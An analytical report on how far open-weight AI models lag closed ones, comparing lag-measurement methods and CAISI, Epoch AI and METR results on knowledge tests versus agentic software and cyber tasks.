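# Why open-weight AI models trail by different margins on knowledge tests and on agent tasks

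## Open-weight models, knowledge tests and agent tasks

An AI language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that a developer sets by training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a paid programming interface. Open-weight models reach the level of the best closed models some months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, has tracked the delay since early 2025.

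Releasing a model's weights means publishing a set of files with a licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers its V4.1 Flash model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the permissive MIT licence, with a few commands that download and start it. The files can be very large. Those of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), so only those who can pay for a good deal of data-centre hardware can run the model. Some licences also carry conditions. Moonshot AI asks certain businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed.

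Four open-weight models stand out at the start of December 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In August, TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) described GLM-5.3, from another Beijing company, Z.ai, as an update focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, followed in September and replaces the company's older flagship, V4 Pro, until a V4.1 Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026). Amazon (2026) released the newest model, Ergo, on December 1 for software engineering and office work.

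The leading closed models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in mid-November, and Amazon still used its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in the comparison it published with Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on an index built to track models over time, and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. That figure covers all of a model's abilities together, but many people who work with these models think the delay is longer for carrying out a job than for answering a question.

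### A question and a job

A static test consists of separate questions, each of which the model answers in one reply without taking any other action. The usual example is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by experts with doctorates. Questions were included if both experts who tried them answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On GPQA, experts answer 65% of questions correctly and skilled non-experts 34%, even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

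Here is an invented question of this type, easier than the real ones. Cosmic rays create muons 15 kilometres above the ground, and the muons fly straight down at 0.998 times the speed of light. A muon at rest lives 2.2 microseconds on average. What share of the muons reach the ground: one in eight billion, 3%, 24% or 76%?

The model receives this text with a standard instruction. One that Epoch AI has used begins "Answer the following multiple choice question" and specifies the last line of the reply. The model has to recall that time runs slower for fast-moving particles, find the factor (about 15.8 at this speed), stretch the average life to about 35 microseconds, and compare that with the 50 microseconds the trip takes. The surviving share is e^(−50/35), or 24%. A model that leaves out relativity gets one in eight billion, and a model that calculates the share that decays gets 76%. The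 model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, but it receives no new information during that time, and nothing outside it changes. A short program then reads the chosen letter and compares it with the key.

Scores can vary even with this simple procedure. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results. It once measured 55% for a Claude model whose developer had reported 65%, and it attributed the difference to the settings. A bigger problem now is that top scores are close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

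In an agentic task, the model uses tools over many steps, and the grade depends on the result. In CAISI's PortBench, for example, the model receives a working command-line tool (a program operated by typing commands) written in one programming language and must rewrite it in another.

Suppose the tool is a Python program that filters and sorts tables, and the new language is Rust. The model starts by listing the files and reading the source code. It writes a first version in Rust, tries to compile it, and corrects the errors the compiler reports. Then it might run both programs on the same table and find that they treat empty cells differently. It finds the rule in the source code, changes its own code, and may notice that the change has broken the sorting. Nobody tells it which features matter or when the work is done. When it stops or runs out of budget, CAISI runs the new program on test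 cases the model has never seen and records the percentage that pass.

The budget is one million weighted tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. CAISI counts each token the model writes as one and each new token it reads as 0.23. It also adds 0.02 for every input token, including the history the model rereads at every step.

Like the muon question, the port requires knowledge, in this case of Rust, and some careful reasoning. The model also has to plan, keep track of what it has done, read error messages correctly, question its own work and be reliable. If a job has 100 steps and any wrong step is fatal, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts, while a model at 98% finishes 13%. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success rates, but small differences in reliability still produce larger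 gaps on longer jobs.

In spring 2026 CAISI gave both tests to DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench they scored 44% and 78%.

### From short answers to long jobs

Other common tests fall between the muon question and jobs much longer than the port. CAISI set the limits below, except those in the last row, which come from a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

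| Test | What the model has to do | What counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Choose an answer to a science question | The right option | One reply |
| FrontierScience, Olympiad track | Give a short answer to a science problem | An answer that a grading model accepts | One reply |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault in a real software project | Share of test cases passed | 500,000 weighted tokens |
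| PortBench | Rewrite a tool in another language | Share of hidden test cases passed | 1 million weighted tokens |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack | Share of capability flags captured | 300 messages |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | Steps completed | 100 million tokens |

The evaluators estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, TechInformed reported. That makes it a long-horizon task, meaning an agentic task that would take a skilled person hours or more. Two frequently mentioned public tests are also in the agentic part of the scale. In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, while DeepSWE requires extended changes to software.

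The line between static and agentic tests is blurred. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives scores for it both with and without tools. A model that searches the web repeatedly before answering is doing something like agentic work. Popular summary scores also mix the two kinds of test. The Intelligence Index described in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* combines nine tests, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and a set of office tasks. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on this index in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. A model's lag on such an average is a poor guide to its lag on either kind of test.

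### Where the abilities come from

Training has two main phases. In the first, pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token a little more likely. To predict a passage about muons well, a model has to learn something about muons, and it acquires most of its knowledge in this phase. The text includes a lot of code, so a pretrained model can also write a Rust function. The text contains far fewer records of how someone worked through a long task, including the failed attempts.

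Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it teaches the model to reason, follow instructions and act. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes whatever led to success more likely. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a shift from practising on questions with checkable answers to practising in complex environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic grader. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training, according to IT之家's *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026). Its score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE. These are the developer's own figures on public tests, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar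 tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* similarly describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training.

A model only produces text, so an agentic test needs software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, to turn that text into action. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the output, repeating this until the model declares the job finished or the budget runs out. It also selects what to keep when the history grows too long for the model to read. An agentic score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. CAISI uses the same simple scaffold for all models in most of its agentic tests, but developers often use their own. Moonshot AI, for example, ran Kimi K3 on DeepSWE in its Kimi Code product, while the test's official leaderboard uses a different scaffold. CAISI notes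 that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' and thinks that instructions, scaffold and token budget are the likely reasons.

### Is the lag really longer?

Open-weight models can trail by different numbers of points on two tests even when they are the same number of months behind on both. The CAISI gaps of six points on one test and 34 on another are therefore not enough to conclude that the lag in months differs. In the 100-step job above, suppose closed models need three months to get from 98% to 99% reliability per step. Open-weight models three months behind would then trail by one point on a one-step test and by more than 20 on the whole job.

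Amazon has published a real example of the same difficulty. On its internal set of "Ultra Long Horizon" tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13.1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the best closed models of the previous generation, scored 7.3 and 5.7. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore ahead of both on these tasks, and its 59.5-point gap to Claude Fable 5.2 may correspond to a time lag of ordinary length.

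The question is therefore whether open-weight models take more months to match a closed model on agentic tasks than on static tests, whether the delay grows as the tasks get longer, and, if so, why. Forecasters of misuse need to know because nobody can recall published weights, and people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards. If forecasters estimate the lag from question-and-answer tests, they could predict too early a date for when anyone can run a capable attacking agent.

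There are four main possible explanations, and they predict different results. Developers may have trained, knowingly or not, on the published tests, in which case open-weight models should also do worse on unpublished static questions. Developers may lack good records of long jobs to train on, or they may have done less reinforcement learning on such jobs. In either case, the models should trail on published tests too, and by more as tasks get longer. If the cause is instead the scaffolds and token budgets, much of the difference should disappear once every model has a scaffold that suits it and enough tokens to finish.

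Task length alone does not seem to explain the gap. In the same Amazon comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the public agentic benchmark DeepSWE, and Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. The tasks on which Kimi fell so far behind are longer than most, but Amazon has also kept them out of training, so that result could reflect their length, the lack of exposure to them, or both.

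## How a lag in months is calculated

To compare the lag on two tests, an analyst has to convert scores into months. The lag is the time between closed models reaching a given level and an open-weight model reaching it. Analysts calculate it in three ways, and the results for the same model can differ by several months.

### Timing each level

The simplest method uses one test at a time. The analyst picks a series of score levels, say every five percentage points, and for each level counts the days from when the first closed model reaches it until the first open-weight model does. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same type, on 20 January 2025. For any level that these two were the first closed and open-weight models to reach, the lag is 130 days, or 4.3 months.

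Raschka counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score, and gets the same 130 days for R1.

Both versions need only two scores and two dates, but the dates are right only if the evaluator tested the first open-weight model and the first closed model that could reach a given level. Leaving out that open-weight model makes the lag too long, because a later model's date is used instead, and leaving out the closed model makes it too short. Chance also affects the dates, because the first model past a level is often one that happened to score above its usual standard. Evaluators tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances of an early lucky result.

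Scores jump between releases, so an open-weight model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier closed one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) therefore measured Kimi K3's lag from two closed models, the one scoring just below it and the one scoring just above. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, those models came out 49 and 37 days before Kimi K3, respectively, so the lag was between 1.2 and 1.6 months.

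### Looking back and looking ahead

A forward lag is the time open-weight models will take to reach the current closed frontier. A backward lag is the time since the closed frontier was at the level the best open-weight model has now reached. The 130 days between the closed model o1-preview and the open-weight model R1 were a forward lag in September 2024, when nobody could yet know the figure, and a backward lag in January 2025. For today's models, analysts can measure only the backward lag and can only forecast the forward lag.

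Averaging past catch-ups does not solve this problem, because the average leaves out every level that closed models have reached but open-weight models have not. Those levels probably include the ones that take open-weight models longest to reach.

A backward lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, and Raschka put the lag at 93 days. The reported figure therefore depends on whether an analyst measures the lag at release or on an average day. If a new open-weight leader came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would average 109 days.

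### Putting different tests on one scale

Some tests are nearly solved, others have barely begun to separate the models, and few models take all of them. Educational testers had a similar problem with students who sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI uses its simplest form, in which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

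p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, p is 73%, and if it is two units higher, p is 88%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7.

A program estimates every θ and δ from the test results, since neither is observed directly. It starts with guesses, uses them to predict every result, and adjusts them until the predictions stop getting closer to the actual results. This puts two models that took different tests on one scale, provided that other models took both tests.

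CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole tests and adds a slope for each one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

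A benchmark's slope strongly affects the score gap between two models. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The ten-point difference in ECI therefore produces a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

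Item response theory provides estimates of models' abilities, but the analyst also needs release dates to calculate a lag in months. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI had released on 20 April, a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On these figures, a closed model had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least 153 days, or about five months, before Kimi K2.6 was released.

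Epoch's own rule is more generous to open-weight models because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. The 90% range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch re-estimates all abilities many times on resampled data, and treats an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch then found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time between the two dates averaged four months. It averaged six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher. Noisier data shorten the lag under the 5% rule, because more closed models then count as statistically tied with the open-weight model.

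### Fitting trend lines

The third method smooths out the jumps between releases. The analyst fits one line to the frontier scores of closed models over time and another to those of open-weight models, then measures the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it uses the whole record and shows whether the distance is growing. For Kimi K3's release date, the fitted lines gave lags of 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 months on ECI. These lines compare Chinese with American models, which is close to, but not the same as, comparing open-weight with closed models.

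If both frontiers advance in straight lines, the backward lag is the gap between them divided by the closed frontier's yearly gain, and the forward lag is the gap divided by the open-weight frontier's yearly gain. Suppose the closed frontier is eight points ahead and rises by 15 points a year, while the open-weight frontier rises by 12. The closed frontier was at today's open-weight level 8/15 of a year ago, a backward lag of 6.4 months. Open-weight models will reach today's closed level in 8/12 of a year, a forward lag of eight months. The two lags are equal only if both frontiers improve at the same speed. scaling01 used its ECI lines to estimate that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

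A fitted line hides sudden changes, and extending it is risky. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to past lags on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero around that date. Raschka's figure for the same day, on a related index, is a lag of 93 days.

### Why the composite figures disagree

The most commonly quoted lags come from composite indices and range from just over one month to more than five. Epoch AI found a lag of about 3.5 months in October 2025 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index to measure the lag of each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones. The most recent, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. Lags since 2023 ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

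| Source | Index | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | Average over score levels, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Average over days, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 at release | 3.4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 at announcement | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | Kimi K3 at announcement | 4.4 to 5.3 |
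| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 29 days after its weights came out | 3.1 |

The rise from three to four months in Epoch's figures is weak evidence that the lag grew. Four months is well inside the October interval, and the two averages cover different periods and use different methods. The October figure averages over score levels, so each level counts once, however long it stood as the open-weight record. The May figure averages over days, so it includes the waiting time between releases. Epoch also warned in October that it had not yet scored some of the newest open-weight models, which made the gap at that time look larger than it was.

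Kimi K3 is more instructive, because the same analyst applied the same method to it on both indices and got a lag about three times as long on ECI as on the Artificial Analysis index. The difference has to come from the indices. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its index by hand, and scaling01 calculates that agentic tests and short coding problems make up 58% of it. Epoch AI sets no weights by hand. Its *Overview* describes ECI as a combination of 41 tests in which a model gains more from doing well on the harder ones, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups these tests into coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. The preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

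ECI still depends on which tests exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, points out that splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight. CAISI weights five domains equally, includes tests it has not published, and estimates a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

If open-weight models are further behind on agentic work, their lag should be longer on the index with the most agentic work. For Kimi K3, it is shorter. This does not refute the idea, since much of the Intelligence Index consists of short tasks, but composite figures alone cannot support it.

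Raschka used a different index from the same company, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which falls between scaling01's two results. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. All these lags are between public releases and could be shorter or longer if counted from the day each developer finished training.

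### Score gaps grow while the lag stands still

The same gap in scores can correspond to different lags in months. Epoch described its eight-point gap in May 2026 as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Yet the lag was four months by Epoch's generous rule and six by its strict one. The lag for a given gap depends on how fast the closed frontier was advancing at the time and which company was advancing it.

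The mismatch is much worse on long tasks. The table below extends the earlier example to tasks of other lengths. The closed model again gets 99% of steps right, the open-weight model gets 98% right, as closed models did three months earlier, and a single mistake fails the whole task.

| Steps in the job | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap in points | Ratio of the odds | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
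| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3 months |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 3 months |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 | 3.8 | 3 months |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 0.7 | 161 | 3 months |

The gap in points grows with the length of the job and then almost disappears, because both models nearly always fail at 500 steps. The ratio of their odds of success keeps growing as jobs get longer. Only the lag is the same in every row, because three months earlier the closed model also succeeded on 98% of steps and would have had the open-weight model's score on each of these jobs.

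### If one ability drove every score

The table shows a special case of a general argument. Suppose a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on every test, and let C(t) be the closed frontier's ability at date t. Suppose also that open-weight models today have the ability closed models had L months ago, C(today − L). For each test, some function f converts ability into a score, so the open-weight score today is f(C(today − L)). The closed frontier had the same score L months ago, so the lag on each test is L.

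The lag L does not depend on the shape of f, as long as more ability always means a higher score. Another test may have a much steeper function, but the lag on it is still L. Compounding over 100 steps changes f but does not change L. So if open-weight models are four months behind on science questions and eight months behind on long agentic tasks, either the agentic tasks draw on a second ability in which open-weight models are further behind, or something is wrong with the measurement.

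This distinction separates the four explanations from the previous section into two groups. A shortage of training data for agents, or less reinforcement learning on long jobs, would leave open-weight models weaker in a second ability. Exposure to the published tests, unsuitable scaffolds and tight token budgets would be measurement faults. Open-weight and closed models with the same ability would then get different scores, so the analyst would in effect be using two different functions f for one test.

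### How well the assumptions hold

Ho and colleagues used a single number to represent each model's ability, fitting these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. For tests with more than 40 scores, this number explained 81% of the variation on average. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between ECI and a second measure built from different tests, across 118 model versions.

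That correlation covers models of very different strength, and almost any two tests rank a 2026 model above one from 2024. A correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical disagreement of 0.31 standard deviations (the square root of 1 − 0.95²). In the same paper, the frontier rises by about 1.2 standard deviations a year, so 0.31 corresponds to roughly three months of progress, which is about the size of the lags in dispute. A single ability could therefore summarize several years of AI progress very well and still miss a real three-month difference between static and agentic tests.

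There is also direct evidence of a second ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that requires identifying places in images, while Google's models did better than predicted on the image test. They cite Greg Burnham, also at Epoch, who looked for the main patterns in roughly the same data. The first was general ability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. *A benchmark is a sensor* adds that each test measures several abilities in different proportions, so a coding test with agents also partly measures mathematical skill. A purely agentic weakness in open-weight models would therefore affect many tests, though to a lesser degree.

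A single open-weight model can lag by different amounts in different domains. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Its lag was therefore about six months overall but only about four on cyberattack tasks, which are largely agentic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only to the older Opus 4.5 on long ones. Lags can also be longer on tests that don't involve agents. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, compared with its general estimate of four months.

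Epoch also publishes versions of ECI for single domains, which are useful for comparing one model with another. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does better on mathematics tests than on the rest. But Epoch scales every domain to rise at the same pace as the general index, so these versions cannot show whether one domain has advanced faster than another.

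The argument also holds only if tests still separate the models, which GPQA Diamond hardly does. CAISI measured 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, although Anthropic released them almost four months apart. An open-weight model that scores 91% could match either, and the standard error of about two points makes the matching date even more uncertain. On a nearly solved test, the lag may look short because old and new closed models get about the same score.

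Several companies make up "the closed frontier", which also complicates the calculation. On each test, the frontier is whichever closed model does best, which might be a Claude model on coding and a Gemini model on images. If developers specialise, an open-weight model can be four months behind every closed developer in general ability but more than four months behind the best closed score on most individual tests.

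### Time horizons

The same score can mean different things on different tests, and agentic tasks vary in length from minutes to days, so METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software. It pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

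The curve has the same form as the item response model, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. METR therefore measures difficulty by timing people, whereas CAISI estimates it from the models' results. But a task's difficulty depends only partly on its length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

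Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which gives a short formula for the lag. Let the closed frontier's horizon be H today, and let it double every d months. It was then H × 2^(−L/d) at a point L months ago. To find the backward lag, set this equal to today's open-weight horizon, h, and solve for L:

L = d × log₂(H / h).

Open-weight models are one doubling time behind if closed models can do tasks twice as long, and two doubling times behind if closed models can do tasks four times as long. A large ratio can therefore mean a modest lag when the length of tasks that models can do is growing fast.

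Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applied this kind of fit to METR's data in September and reported a lag of 4.4 months, a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models and a horizon ratio of 1.74. These numbers agree with the formula, since log₂(1.74) is 0.80 and 0.80 × 5.5 is 4.4. With the four-month doubling time that scaling01 gives for software tasks, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months. Mozilla also writes that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours and that neither does on tasks over twelve. That reads too much into a 50% horizon, at which a model still fails half the time.

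The 4.4-month lag seems to be good evidence for a single ability, since it is close to Epoch's four months for general capability. Ho and colleagues also found that their general ability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, explained 75% on its own, so it predicts fairly well how long a software task a model can do. Like the correlation of 0.95, this relationship still leaves room for a difference of a few months.

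Mozilla's fit lacks recent data on open-weight models. The open-weight models in METR's update log, which runs to May 2026, are DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models from Alibaba, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. METR added the last of these in November 2025. After that it added at least eight closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but none of the open-weight models that led in 2026. The data on the newest closed models is also a problem, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction".

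Mozilla also found that open-weight horizons doubled every 3.9 months, faster than the 5.5 months for closed models. If these rates held, the forward lag would be 0.80 × 3.9, or 3.1 months, shorter than the backward lag. Open-weight models would gain about 0.075 doublings on closed ones every month and catch up after just under 11 months, in the summer of 2027 counting from Mozilla's September edition.

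The same two doubling times can be used to estimate the lag at earlier dates. If the lag was 4.4 months in September 2026, it must have been about 8.5 months in November 2025, when METR added its last open-weight model. The lag would then have shrunk by nearly half during ten months in which METR published no open-weight measurements. If the 4.4 months instead describes the models METR had tested, it is a figure for late 2025 and leaves out later models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

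## Results on knowledge tests and on software and office tasks

A fair comparison of the two lags requires running the same models on both kinds of test under the same conditions. CAISI has come closest to doing this. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published results for four leading Chinese open-weight models and several closed American ones on science questions, mathematics, software tasks and hacking exercises.

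### CAISI's results in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American model on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and Artificial Analysis (2025) saw the model as another sign that reinforcement learning was improving performance on long tasks with tools. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

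| Test | Kind | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Static | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU (many languages) | Static | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 77.7 |
| GPQA | Static | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Static | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Static | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 |
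| SWE-bench Verified | Agentic | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | Agentic | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (hacking) | Agentic | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 |

GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by half a point on MMLU-Pro and by 33.5 points on Cybench. Much of that contrast comes from the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, where even the best models score about 90%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, partly correct for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. A gap of 0.69 in log-odds means one model's odds are twice the other's. By this measure, GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by an average of 0.25 on the five static tests and 0.78 on the three agentic ones. Its leads over DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 0.57 and 0.99 respectively. Open-weight models had therefore closed more than half of the static gap in a few months but only about a fifth of the agentic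 gap.

The release dates show the same pattern. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and it beat Kimi K2 Thinking on all three agentic tests. Kimi therefore trailed by at least 168 days, or 5.5 months, on those tests. But it beat Opus 4 by 5 to 18 points on GPQA and both mathematics tests.

Opus 4 was a specialist, though, since it also beat GPT-5 on two of the agentic tests but scored ten and 25 points lower in mathematics. A model that trails Opus 4 in coding and leads it in mathematics has the same profile as GPT-5, so this result may have more to do with Anthropic than with open-weight models. CAISI also left out Google's models. An older Gemini model might have matched Kimi K2 Thinking on the static tests, which would mean a longer lag on those tests.

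OpenAI's gpt-oss has almost the opposite profile to Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored lowest on all three knowledge tests but beat both Chinese models and Claude Opus 4 on Cybench. It was not a strong agent in general, since it did worse than the Chinese models on SWE-bench Verified. Still, an open-weight model can be better at hacking exercises than at answering questions, which suggests that any weakness on agent tasks comes from how particular developers train their models.

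### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The widely quoted lag of eight months comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. CAISI chose its nine tests before it saw the results, so it could not pick ones the model did badly on. It ran V4 Pro on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave every model the same scaffold and token budget. The budget was one million weighted tokens on both PortBench and the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond. As a check, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which rules out faults that spoil single answers but not faults that appear only when a model uses tools over many steps.

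On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent. The last column is GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro in log-odds, calculated from those rounded scores.

| Test | Kind | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in log-odds |
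|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Static | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 0.28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agentic | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 0.40 |
| GPQA Diamond | Static | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 0.98 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Static | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | 1.49 |
| PortBench | Agentic | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 1.51 |
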